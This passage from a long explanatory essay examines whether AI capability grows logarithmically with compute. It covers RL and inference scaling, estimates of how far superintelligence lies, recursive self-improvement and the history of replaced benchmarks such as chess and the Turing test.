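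Gundlach and colleagues judged from published comparisons that most historical web datasets were within a factor of three of one another, though the makers of one newer dataset claimed a tenfold gain. Epoch AI says in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that most software progress might be due to data quality, and that relaxing some common assumptions could shift estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

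This matters for the logarithmic claim because a filter is easy to rerun but the supply of good text is limited. If much of the past gain came from choosing better text, a chart of capability against compute shows the combined effect of more compute and better text.

### GPT-5 against GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is the clearest known case of capability rising while training compute fell. Earlier numbered generations of GPT each used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, yet Ho and colleagues score GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5, on its high reasoning setting, at 2.65. That gap equals a year of progress at the frontier. Based on the average slope from the Llama families, matching it by compute alone would take a 28-fold increase. Estimates from the individual families range from 16-fold to about 106-fold.

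According to Epoch AI, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training until about September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the post-training methods behind reasoning models let a developer cut pre-training compute by roughly a factor of ten without losing performance. In its example, a developer could match a model that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI warns that the factor of ten is based on limited data and varies by benchmark.

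OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, since larger models are slower to experiment with and Anthropic's models were ahead in coding. We can therefore learn from GPT-5 what OpenAI could do with a smaller model by August 2025, but very little about whether a larger one would have been even better.

GPT-4.5 may have done about as well as its compute predicted. The blogger tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* and found GPT-4.5 on or above it, assuming ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. But Epoch AI's listed figures for the two models imply a factor of only 3, and the figure that Mertens and colleagues used implies about 190. GPT-4.5's performance would be very good for 3 times the compute but very disappointing for 190 times.

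The comparison refutes the idea that capability depends on training compute alone. It doesn't test the narrower claim that each tenfold increase adds an equal step in capability when the methods stay the same, because OpenAI changed the methods. Altman's version is even harder to test because it also counts inference compute. If the compute used for experiments counts too, GPT-5 probably took more than its predecessor, since Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025.

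### Reinforcement learning

OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024 with two charts of accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. One plotted accuracy against the compute used for RL, and the other against the compute used to think before answering. Both used a logarithmic scale, and accuracy rose in roughly a straight line on both. The compute axes had no numbers, so nobody outside OpenAI could work out the gain from a tenfold increase.

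Later models suggest that ten times the compute raises scores by roughly one standard deviation of human performance. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* compares o1-preview, o1 and o3 on AIME and on Codeforces, a programming competition site. Each model beat the last by about that much. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Redwood Research guesses that the step from o1-preview to o1 was similar. But the comparison covers only three models from one company, tested on the kind of problem that RL suits best.

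Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, published measured curves with numbers on both axes. They tested models on 1,000 problems held back from training, with 16 attempts at each, and fitted

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)ᴮ)

- R is the pass rate and C is the compute spent on RL.
- R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches.
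- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain.
- B sets how sharply the pass rate rises.

On a logarithmic compute scale, this is the same logistic curve that describes benchmark scores, with a slope of 2.3 × B per tenfold increase in compute. But here the ceiling can be well below 100%, and it depends on the training recipe as well as the test. A change to the recipe may speed up early progress without raising the ceiling, so a developer who compares two recipes in short runs can pick the wrong one.

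Near its midpoint, the curve is almost indistinguishable from a straight line. For B = 1, the table compares the share of the total gain that a model has made with the share that a straight line through the midpoint would predict.

| RL compute, relative to C_mid | Curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 67% |
| 3.2 | 76% | 79% |
| 10 | 91% | 108% |
| 100 | 99% | 165% |

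*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two shapes on real training runs. The team trained one copy of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on 48,000 mathematics problems, and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 in coding. Both shapes fitted the first 200 training steps almost perfectly. The team then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run flattened and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning.

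On a log scale, a doubling is less than a third of a tenfold step, so the run whose gains stayed on a straight line may have had further to go before they leveled off. Meta also reported that its Muse Spark model's scores rose logarithmically with more RL steps, but those scores were on the training problems, where a model can improve without getting better at new ones.

RL may mainly make a model choose its good strategies more often, which could help explain the flattening, since the gain has to slow down once the model nearly always chooses them. Cheng and colleagues compared solutions to 240 questions before and after training and found that the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Only 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question, and some of those strategies might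 have appeared with more attempts.

Pre-training can raise that limit. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), model size made the most difference in the experiments by Khatri and colleagues. A larger mixture-of-experts model needed only a sixth of the RL compute to match a model with 8 billion parameters, and then surpassed it. So the value of RL compute depends on how much pre-training came before it, which a single logarithm of pre-training and RL compute added together would not reflect.

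RL takes a lot of compute because the model has to write out its attempts. In the runs by Cheng and colleagues, each step used 512 problems, with 16 attempts per problem and up to 16,384 tokens per attempt, for a maximum of about 134 million tokens. According to the survey, the study by Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, which is about 46 years on a single GPU.

The first reasoning models still used little compute for post-training compared with pre-training. If post-training takes 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase in it raises the total by only 9%. The next tenfold increase raises the total by 82%, and the third by 450%. Epoch AI cites an estimate that reasoning post-training was growing tenfold every four months, and in September 2025 it didn't expect that rate to last much more than another year. Some of the fast progress after 2024 therefore came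 from scaling up post-training, which at first added little to total compute because it had started so small.

### Inference compute

A developer can also spend more compute each time the model answers, by letting it write a longer chain of reasoning or make several attempts. Repeated attempts are easier to analyse. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in N attempts is

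1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

A problem that a model solves in 1% of attempts takes about 70 attempts for a 50% chance of a solution, and one that it solves in 0.01% of attempts takes about 7,000. Extra attempts quickly solve the problems that the model could nearly do already. After that, each tenfold increase in attempts helps only with problems that are about a tenth as likely to be solved on each attempt, so how much the score rises depends on how many of those problems the test contains.

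Cheng and colleagues measured this on BoxNet, a planning task. The untrained Qwen model succeeded 3.8% of the time on a single attempt, and 1,024 attempts solved 34% of the problems. The model almost never solved the other two thirds or so, even with a thousandfold increase in inference compute. If every problem had been equally hard, 1,024 attempts would have solved practically all of them. After RL on mathematics problems, the model succeeded 9.9% of the time on a single attempt and solved 51% of the problems with 1,024 attempts.

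On mathematics tests, RL more often raised the success rate for one attempt and lowered it for 1,024 attempts. In those cases, RL seems to have produced during training some of the improvement that repeated attempts would have produced at inference, while losing a few rare solutions. Adding the gains from RL to those from repeated attempts would then count some of the improvement twice.

Repeated attempts help only if someone can recognise the right answer. A program can test code or check a formal proof, but a user with a thousand drafts of a business plan still has to choose one.

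A developer trains a model once but uses inference compute for every answer. A model is usually estimated to use about two operations per parameter for each token it writes. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An answer of 1,000 tokens then takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and an answer made ten times as long by extra reasoning takes 2 × 10¹⁵. If users ask 100 million questions a day, inference will use as much compute as training did in 300 days with the short answers, or in 30 days with the long ones.

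For a rare and valuable problem, such as an open question in mathematics, a developer can justify using thousands of times the usual inference compute on one answer. A benchmark score obtained that way reflects more inference compute than the product most people use, and a chart that plots scores against training compute alone can't show the difference.

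## Whether logarithmic returns put superintelligence far away

If each equal step in capability takes ten times as much compute as the step before, developers will eventually run out of money, electricity or chips. Some people conclude that AI far beyond human ability is a long way off, or even physically impossible. Whether they are right depends on how many steps superintelligence requires and how much difference each step makes.

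### A million times the compute to halve the loss

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues from the 2020 power law, which has an exponent of 0.05, that halving the loss requires doubling compute 20 times, an increase of about a million-fold. If accuracy means one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the computation needed to solve it grows as a fixed power of its size, but the powers they have in mind are rarely above 3.

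Ord thinks OpenAI's charts for o1 look even worse. They show accuracy rising in a straight line against compute on a logarithmic axis, so each extra point of accuracy multiplies the compute needed. This is typical of brute-force methods that try every possible solution. He thinks better algorithms don't change this pattern. They cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year, but the next gain still multiplies it by as much as before.

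The million-fold figure applies to the total loss, most of which no model can remove, so it is less alarming than it looks. In the corrected Chinchilla fit, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times as much compute. At fivefold growth a year, leading developers' compute increases that much in about two and a half years. A floor on the loss produces exactly the bend in the Chinchilla curve that Ord reads as a sign of even worse scaling. The experiments comparing LSTMs with Transformers also suggest that a few changes of method make loss fall faster as compute grows.

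Ord allows that progress may continue. When researchers discovered the scaling laws, training runs were cheap enough that large companies could afford to spend thousands of times more. He also points out that people achieve general intelligence without reading the whole internet, so a far more efficient way to learn must exist. If someone found it, they could use it in data centres built for today's methods, and capability might jump.

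### From IQ 100 to IQ 1,000

The author who proposed 50 IQ points per tenfold increase in effective compute used the figure to argue that there are physical limits. Going from IQ 100 to IQ 1,000 would take 18 orders of magnitude, and the author could find only about 12 without dramatic economic growth:

- Better chips might supply 5 before they reach the Landauer limit, the minimum energy that a conventional computer must use to erase one bit of information.
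- Better algorithms might supply another 5, though the author says this is harder to estimate.
- More data centres might supply 2, since data centres already use roughly 1% of all electricity.

The author estimates that a Dyson swarm, a hypothetical cloud of computers that captures all of the Sun's power, would provide about 25 orders of magnitude more compute than today's AI chips. Allowing for better algorithms as well, the author puts the solar system's ceiling at around IQ 2,000.

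The conclusion changes a lot within the author's range of 25 to 100 points per order of magnitude.

| IQ points per order of magnitude | Orders of magnitude needed for IQ 1,000 | IQ after 12 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 36 | 400 |
| 50 | 18 | 700 |
| 100 | 9 | 1,300 |

IQ 1,000 fits easily within the 12 orders of magnitude if each adds 100 points, but if each adds only 25, even a Dyson swarm and 5 orders of magnitude from algorithms would fall short. The allowance for algorithms is also very uncertain, because nobody knows how many orders of magnitude remain. Better methods supplied more than 4 between 2012 and 2023, according to the 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress.

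An IQ of 1,000 probably doesn't mean anything. On most tests, 15 points are one standard deviation, so a score of 1,000 is 60 standard deviations above the average. If IQ follows a bell curve, the highest score among eight billion people should be about 195, and no comparison with other people could justify a higher one. Scales based on item response theory don't have this limit, because researchers could keep writing harder questions and checking which systems answer them. But the author found that these scales agree with IQ scales only from about IQ 70 to 145, and the argument extends the scale over a range 12 times as wide.

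Superintelligence doesn't require a score of 1,000, since every figure in the last column of the table is far above any human's. The author also believes that a lead of 100 points would be decisive in a conflict if the stronger side could choose the terrain. The author estimates that raising the chance of answering an IQ-test question correctly from 10% to 90% usually takes 25 to 70 points. Even if it takes 70, when the stronger side has a 95% chance of answering a question correctly, a side 100 points behind has only about a 3.5% chance. The stronger side could therefore look for a contest that depends on tasks like this. At 50 points per order of magnitude, and with effective compute growing tenfold a year, AI gains 100 points in two years. The author's range gives one to four years.

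This argument works best for contests that resemble tests. Many conflicts depend on weapons, money or luck, and the weaker side may be able to avoid competing where it is at a disadvantage. But the argument does show that logarithmic returns could make IQ 1,000 very distant without making dangerous AI distant.

### What an equal step is worth

Altman responds to diminishing returns by arguing that the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute adds one step of capability, and each step multiplies economic value by some factor. If the factor is 3, costs grow faster than value. If it is 10, they grow at the same rate, and if it is 20, spending becomes more worthwhile as it grows. Value grows exponentially in all three cases. For it to grow super-exponentially, the factor has to keep rising, for example from 3 to 10 to 30.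 Investment would then eventually pay off, however poor the early returns were.

Altman gives no figures for this. METR's time horizons are indirect evidence. At a four-month doubling time, they grow about eightfold for each tenfold increase in effective compute. If a system's value were proportional to the length of task it can complete, value would grow exponentially, but slightly more slowly than compute. It would grow super-exponentially only if the doubling time kept getting shorter or if long tasks were worth disproportionately more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the response of economic output to AI capability among the quantities that researchers still need to estimate.

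Ord is more cautious in his essay for Forethought, where he thinks financial returns may grow much faster than technical quality. If they grew faster than costs, that would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. But heavy investment is evidence only of what companies expect to earn. According to the IQ argument, value should come in bursts, because the first systems to reach a new level of difficulty will find many valuable problems that nobody could solve before, and later systems will find fewer.

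### Copies, speed and rank

A test score measures how well one system answers, but not how many copies a developer can run or how fast they work. Ryan Greenblatt included both in a June 2025 post for Redwood Research. He considered the gains from better algorithms once AI matched the best human researchers and did all AI research itself. He guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute could give a developer 3 times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and ranked 20 times higher among human professionals.

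For example, a 20-fold improvement would take an AI from being as good as the 1,000th best software engineer to being as good as the 50th best. An AI that is already the best has to be compared with a larger population, so the same improvement would make it as good as the best engineer from 20 Earths.

Greenblatt's median guess is that effective compute would grow by about six orders of magnitude in the first year after full automation.

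| | At full automation | Six orders of magnitude later |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel copies | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed compared with a human | 50 times | 200 times |
| Equivalent number of human workers | 1 million | 4 billion |
| Skill at AI research | 10th best human | best human from about 10 million Earths |

The amount of labour grows 4,000-fold in this example before we count any improvement in skill. Logarithmic returns in test scores therefore put little limit on total output. Other things may limit it, though. Four billion workers have to coordinate, and more thinking doesn't supply the chips or the time that experiments need. Naam has also argued that swarms of AI agents are less effective than many people believe, according to the blog post *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

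Greenblatt prefers a version of the model in which each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability within a profession. He bases this partly on human exams, where GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 ranged from 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT to 1.9 on AP Calculus. He estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5. Comparisons of human brain size with IQ suggest 2 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase in brain size, but they extrapolate from volume differences of only about 12%. He gives them little weight, though they raise his estimate somewhat.

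If we treat these as ordinary IQ standard deviations, 1.2 of them is 18 points, far below the 50 points in the IQ argument. IQ 1,000 would then be 50 orders of magnitude away. But six orders of magnitude would add about 108 points, and Greenblatt expects AI systems that much better, in those numbers and at that speed, to outcompete the whole world at cognitive work. He calls the post more speculative than most of his writing. The figure of six orders of magnitude in a year is also a guess, and it depends on AI research being able to speed itself up enormously.

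### Whether cheap models catch up

Diminishing returns might also stop the biggest spenders from staying ahead. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a small developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a leading developer that starts with the same budget and multiplies it by 3.6 each year. Both train on the same kind of text, and the original Chinchilla exponent sets how fast their loss falls. Each year, better chips give both developers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make that compute 2.8 times as effective.

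The gap in loss after t years is then

gap = A × (3.9ᵗ × C₀)^−0.155 − A × (14ᵗ × C₀)^−0.155

where A is 1,070 and C₀ is the starting compute, about 10²⁰ FLOP. The last column of the table divides the small developer's reducible loss by the leader's.

| Years | Leader's budget | Gap in loss (nats) | Ratio of reducible losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 7 |
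| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 | 52 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the leader ends up spending about as much as the world economy produces in a year. But the models converge only if we measure capability in nats. If equal percentage cuts in reducible loss count as equal steps instead, the leader pulls further ahead every year. Gundlach and colleagues argue that nats capture something important, partly because benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve in loss and so converge too. But scores converge on any test with a maximum score, including one too easy to show the leader's advantage.

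The model also assumes that better algorithms help both developers equally. Cunningham and colleagues cite later estimates that pre-training methods improved by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier. With those figures, the two developers' models still converge, but much later. The formula gives a gap of 0.25 nats after ten years instead of 0.09.

The best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens have been catching up with the best models overall. Those prices are for using a model, and a model that is cheap to use can still have been very expensive to train, so the trend may show how well large developers compress their models. For training itself, Gundlach and colleagues had to use parameter counts as a proxy for compute. They call the results inconclusive and say the gap seems to be constant or growing.

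They also name cases in which their argument may fail. Models trained with reinforcement learning or synthetic data are no longer all learning to imitate the same human text. Some skills, such as arithmetic, affect so few tokens that a large difference in ability can produce only a tiny difference in loss. In a competition, the stronger system can seek out situations that its opponent handles badly, much as in the argument about a 100-point lead. The first case covers much of current practice, since leading developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

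### AI that improves AI

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that if an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, published a reply based on logarithmic returns. If a machine improves at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence after time T grows roughly as T × log T, which is barely faster than linear growth. The centre compares designing machines to playing chess, where extra computing power helps less and less, but concedes that nobody knows whether the comparison holds.

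Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with a condition that researchers can try to measure. Suppose that better methods make AI slightly more capable. The more capable AI then speeds up research, but further improvements may also be harder to find. If the extra help outweighs the extra difficulty, progress accelerates even without more people or chips. The team calls this self-sustaining acceleration, and it occurs when

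return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to methods > 1

Each term is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. The return to research, for example, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

The team estimates that progress becomes self-sustaining if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of their own productivity, the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over 15 points, about a year of progress, research would have to become eight times as productive to meet the condition, but at 9% a point it becomes 3.6 times as productive.

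Logarithmic returns don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration. Capability may rise by only the same amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute, but if each gain multiplies research productivity by a large enough factor, the next gain takes less time.

Neither the 15% threshold nor the 9% estimate is precise. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 2.5 to 10 times a year, apart from one figure for small models. If research effort grew threefold a year, roughly in line with their figures for staff and chips, the return to research could be between 0.8 and 2.1. Doubling the return would halve the 15% threshold, which could put it below the 9% estimate. The team also reports that the 9% figure has been rising.

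Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical. He estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the figures of 9% and 15% imply about 1.7 times. Naam links to the same team's paper for his model, so the difference probably comes mostly from the data he puts into it. He cites OpenAI data in which AI automates only short parts of the research process, and argues that progress needs exponentially growing resources. He also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

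Naam saw no sign of acceleration in September, but METR's November investigation found that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The disagreement is partly about which models to count. The newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) says the acceleration is much clearer when unreleased models are included.

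The evidence for this is hard to check. Anthropic removed most of the material that METR found most useful, because it might help other developers speed up. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement. METR warns that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that they worked up to 12 times as fast with its newest internal model, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

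Code output is a more concrete measure, though it still needs strong assumptions. In July, METR (2026) calculated how much an eightfold increase in code at Anthropic would raise researchers' total output. If the researchers had spent half their time coding, and the new code was as good as the old, a standard economic formula gives an increase in total output by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Other versions of the formula also gave more than 2. But researchers who each produce twice as much may still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

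Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agrees that AI is speeding up research but says it is hard to tell by how much. He also reports METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). However, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned stock-market listing that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal essay by an OpenAI employee, quotes the filing and notes that some sceptics attribute the progress to Anthropic's spending on compute instead. METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully rule out this explanation, because the spending also pays for experiments and for running the AI assistants.

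New training methods can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Those models first appeared during METR's comparison period, so their arrival alone can't explain the later doubling. Further improvements to their training might explain some of it.

Progress could also double in speed without becoming self-sustaining. Anthropic is still adding staff and chips, and we can't tell from METR's figure what would happen if it stopped adding them. The acceleration may also be brief. Suppose training has two stages that use equal compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that stage's compute to zero, the total would fall only by half.

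Time is another constraint. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that capability can head towards infinity by a fixed date only if the time needed to produce each new generation of AI shrinks rapidly towards zero. Even if that time doesn't shrink so quickly, growth can still be faster than exponential. Effective compute would then curve upwards on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth is a straight line.

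Even a self-sustaining loop might not lead to superintelligence in the usual sense. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so better algorithms might produce superhuman AI researchers without providing the data needed to improve other abilities. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, also questions the common assumption that general superintelligence would arrive soon after AI systems took over AI research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to improve at AI research as they did at mathematics, where they went from failing at four-digit addition to solving famous open problems in about three years. But a program can check many results in both fields within hours or days, and there is no equally quick check on a new drug or a city plan.

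## Why tests of machine intelligence are replaced once machines pass them

People can say when superintelligence arrived only if they agree that it has, and they have rarely agreed about lesser milestones. Since 1997, machines have beaten the world chess champion, passed for human in conversation, outscored most candidates on a law exam and solved puzzles meant to be easy for people but hard for computers. After each success, many people decided that the test hadn't measured intelligence, and researchers turned to a harder one.

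### What would show that someone moved the goalposts

Replacing a test doesn't by itself move the goalposts. Four conditions have to hold:

- The same people set the old standard and the new one.
- Both standards are for the same term, such as "intelligence" or "AGI".
- They raised the standard after a system had met the old one.
- They raised it because a system had met it.

Many complaints that the standard for machine intelligence has moved fail because they compare the standards of different people. If a chess fan in 1990 thought a computer champion would be intelligent, and an AI researcher in 2026 thinks intelligence means being able to do a whole job, neither has changed their mind.

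Motive is the hardest condition to establish. People who drop a test may have learned something from how the machine passed it, or they may just dislike the result. If they had already pointed out the test's weaknesses while machines were still failing it, the machine's success didn't cause their doubts.

Some people say in advance that machines passing their test won't change their minds. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* treats a list of simple mistakes by language models as strong evidence that AGI needs new breakthroughs, but says that later success on the same problems would be no evidence that it doesn't. That is reasonable if developers read the list and fix those particular mistakes, as the author expects. Dismissing later success wouldn't be a change of standard, since the author announced it in advance, but it does mean that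 machines can't disprove the author's view by solving these problems.

### Other reasons for replacing a test

A machine may be able to pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Suppose that 90% of competent lawyers pass an exam and only 10% of other people do. A pass then multiplies the odds that a person is competent by nine. But suppose that a machine trained on thousands of similar questions would pass 90% of the time whether or not it could do a lawyer's work. A pass then doesn't change the odds that the machine is competent. An examiner who changes the exam for this reason hasn't changed the standard of competence.

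IQ tests are an extreme example. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe described a program of about 960 lines, with a list of 25,143 words, that scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests. The program could do nothing except answer IQ test questions. It recognised a few common types, such as number sequences with a missing term, and scored no better than guessing on the rest.

Tests of AI are especially likely to be poor proxies because test designers need questions whose answers are easy to check, and developers need the same kind of questions for reinforcement learning. The skills that are easiest to test are therefore often among the easiest to train.

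Another explanation is the "AI effect", a tendency not to call anything machines can do "intelligence". According to Deni Ellis Béchard's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2025), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people protect their sense of being special by dismissing an ability as mechanical once a machine has it.

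Santoro and Monin (2023) tested this idea in five studies with 5,111 people. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes the main experiment. The researchers listed 20 human attributes. A survey of 200 people confirmed that the public sees AI as close to humans on ten of them, such as using language and logic, and far behind on the other ten, such as having a sense of humour, beliefs and relationships. About 800 people then read an article about either AI or trees and rated how essential each attribute is to being human.

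Participants who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the attributes that AI lacks. But they didn't give lower ratings to language or logic, although the researchers had expected them to. This supports only part of Hofstadter's account, because people don't seem to dismiss the abilities that machines have. Moreover, the participants were rating what makes someone human, which isn't the same as what makes a system intelligent.

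*Moving the Goal Posts*, a study of art, found a similar shift. In its experiment, people who evaluated an AI-made sculpture and then a human-made one cared more about criteria that don't apply well to AI than did people who saw only human work. Discussions in Reddit art forums and reviews on Artnet, an art website, shifted in the same direction after the release of ChatGPT. Many other things changed in that period, so the experiment is better evidence than the discussions and reviews.

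Finally, a vague term may need a more precise definition as systems approach what it describes. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. Researchers took up the term in the early 2000s to distinguish their goal from narrow systems that read postcodes or detected credit card fraud. It hardly mattered then whether AGI had to match people or exceed them, or whether it had to do physical work. These distinctions matter now because AI's abilities have improved unevenly, so a system can meet one definition well before another. Toner thinks that today's systems meet some people's definitions and fall far short of others'.

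The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares this to driving towards the Bay Area. From a thousand miles away, "the Bay Area" is a good enough destination, but a driver who is nearly there needs to know which city to go to. Choosing San Francisco at that point doesn't move the destination. The choice can look suspicious, though, if the driver always picks the furthest city, and experiments on the AI effect suggest that people might choose standards for machine intelligence this way.

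### Chess

In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon wrote that people generally believe skilful chess requires thinking, and that a good chess machine would force them either to accept that machines can think or to narrow their idea of thinking. In 1979, Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone, and that any program that could would have general intelligence and might get bored of chess.

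In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 over six games. It examined about 200 million positions a second and could only play chess. Béchard notes that chess then quickly lost its importance in discussions of intelligence. Go, a board game with far more possible positions, took its place until Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players between 2015 and 2017.

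Hofstadter had changed his mind by 1996, when Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov. He told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He comes close to meeting all four conditions, even though he had warned about the AI effect himself. But he still thought that intelligence meant a general ability, which Deep Blue plainly lacked. He changed his view of chess because a machine could reach championship level largely by searching through moves, which few people had expected in 1979.

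Chess is therefore a clear example of a poor proxy for general intelligence. People who play it brilliantly can also hold a conversation and learn other games, so before 1997 it was natural to assume that a machine champion could too. Shannon's prediction was also right, since most people narrowed their idea of what requires thinking.

### The Turing test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong just as often if a machine took the man's place. Later researchers use a version in which the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human.

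Turing thought it absurd to settle whether machines can think by surveying how people use the word "think", so he didn't claim that a machine that passed his test would think in the ordinary sense. He predicted that by about 2000, the average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning, and that educated people would talk of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them.

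Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of UC San Diego tested language models in several versions of the game. In a simple version, the interrogator talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) found that GPT-4 convinced interrogators it was human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), the figures were 54% and 67%. Jones and Bergen called this a pass because interrogators did no better than chance against GPT-4. By that standard, a machine can pass even if interrogators judge it to be human less often than they do real people.

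The 2025 study used a stricter version, closer to Turing's, in which the interrogator compares two partners directly. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, interrogators used a split screen to chat with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, knowing that only one was human. They then had to choose the human. Nearly 500 people took part, some of them undergraduates and others from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. They played 1,023 games, according to Particle News' *Study finds GPT-4.5 can be mistaken for a human*.

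Some models received a "persona" prompt, an instruction to play a particular kind of person with a particular writing style. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was a baseline.

| System | Persona prompt | Games in which interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 23% |
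| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 was given the prompt, interrogators picked it as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person. They identified the machine correctly in only 27% of games, far below the 70% in Turing's forecast. They picked Llama as the human in 56% of games, which was statistically indistinguishable from chance, so it passed too.

The prompt matters more than anything else in the table, because it doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing the model's knowledge or reasoning ability. Interrogators were responding to tone, humour and human-seeming mistakes. ELIZA's 23% score suggests that some interrogators weren't very careful, or that some of their human partners were unconvincing.

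A critic who examined the published data online reported that interrogators began to beat the best model after seven or eight replies, and blamed the short time limit for the model's success. In the researchers' 15-minute version of the test, interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59.3% of games, according to Particle News. If that figure is right, longer conversations don't reliably expose the machine, although we can't tell how much of the drop from 73% came from the extra time rather than the change of model.

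Bergen now says that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" and that the results force people to rethink it. He and Jones had expressed the same doubt in 2023, when GPT-4 was still well behind real people, so the poor-proxy explanation fits them better than the charge of moving the goalposts. They reported then that interrogators relied mainly on linguistic style (35%) and on social and emotional traits (27%), and they acknowledged the test's limits as a measure of intelligence.

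The public's reaction is harder to explain. Béchard points out that GPT-4.5 passing the Turing test barely made the news, although the test had been the main benchmark for machine intelligence since 1950. The AI effect might explain this, but so might familiarity, since millions of people had already been talking to chatbots for over two years. Turing's forecast that people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted has come only half true, because people do speak that way but someone usually contradicts them.

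### Professional exams

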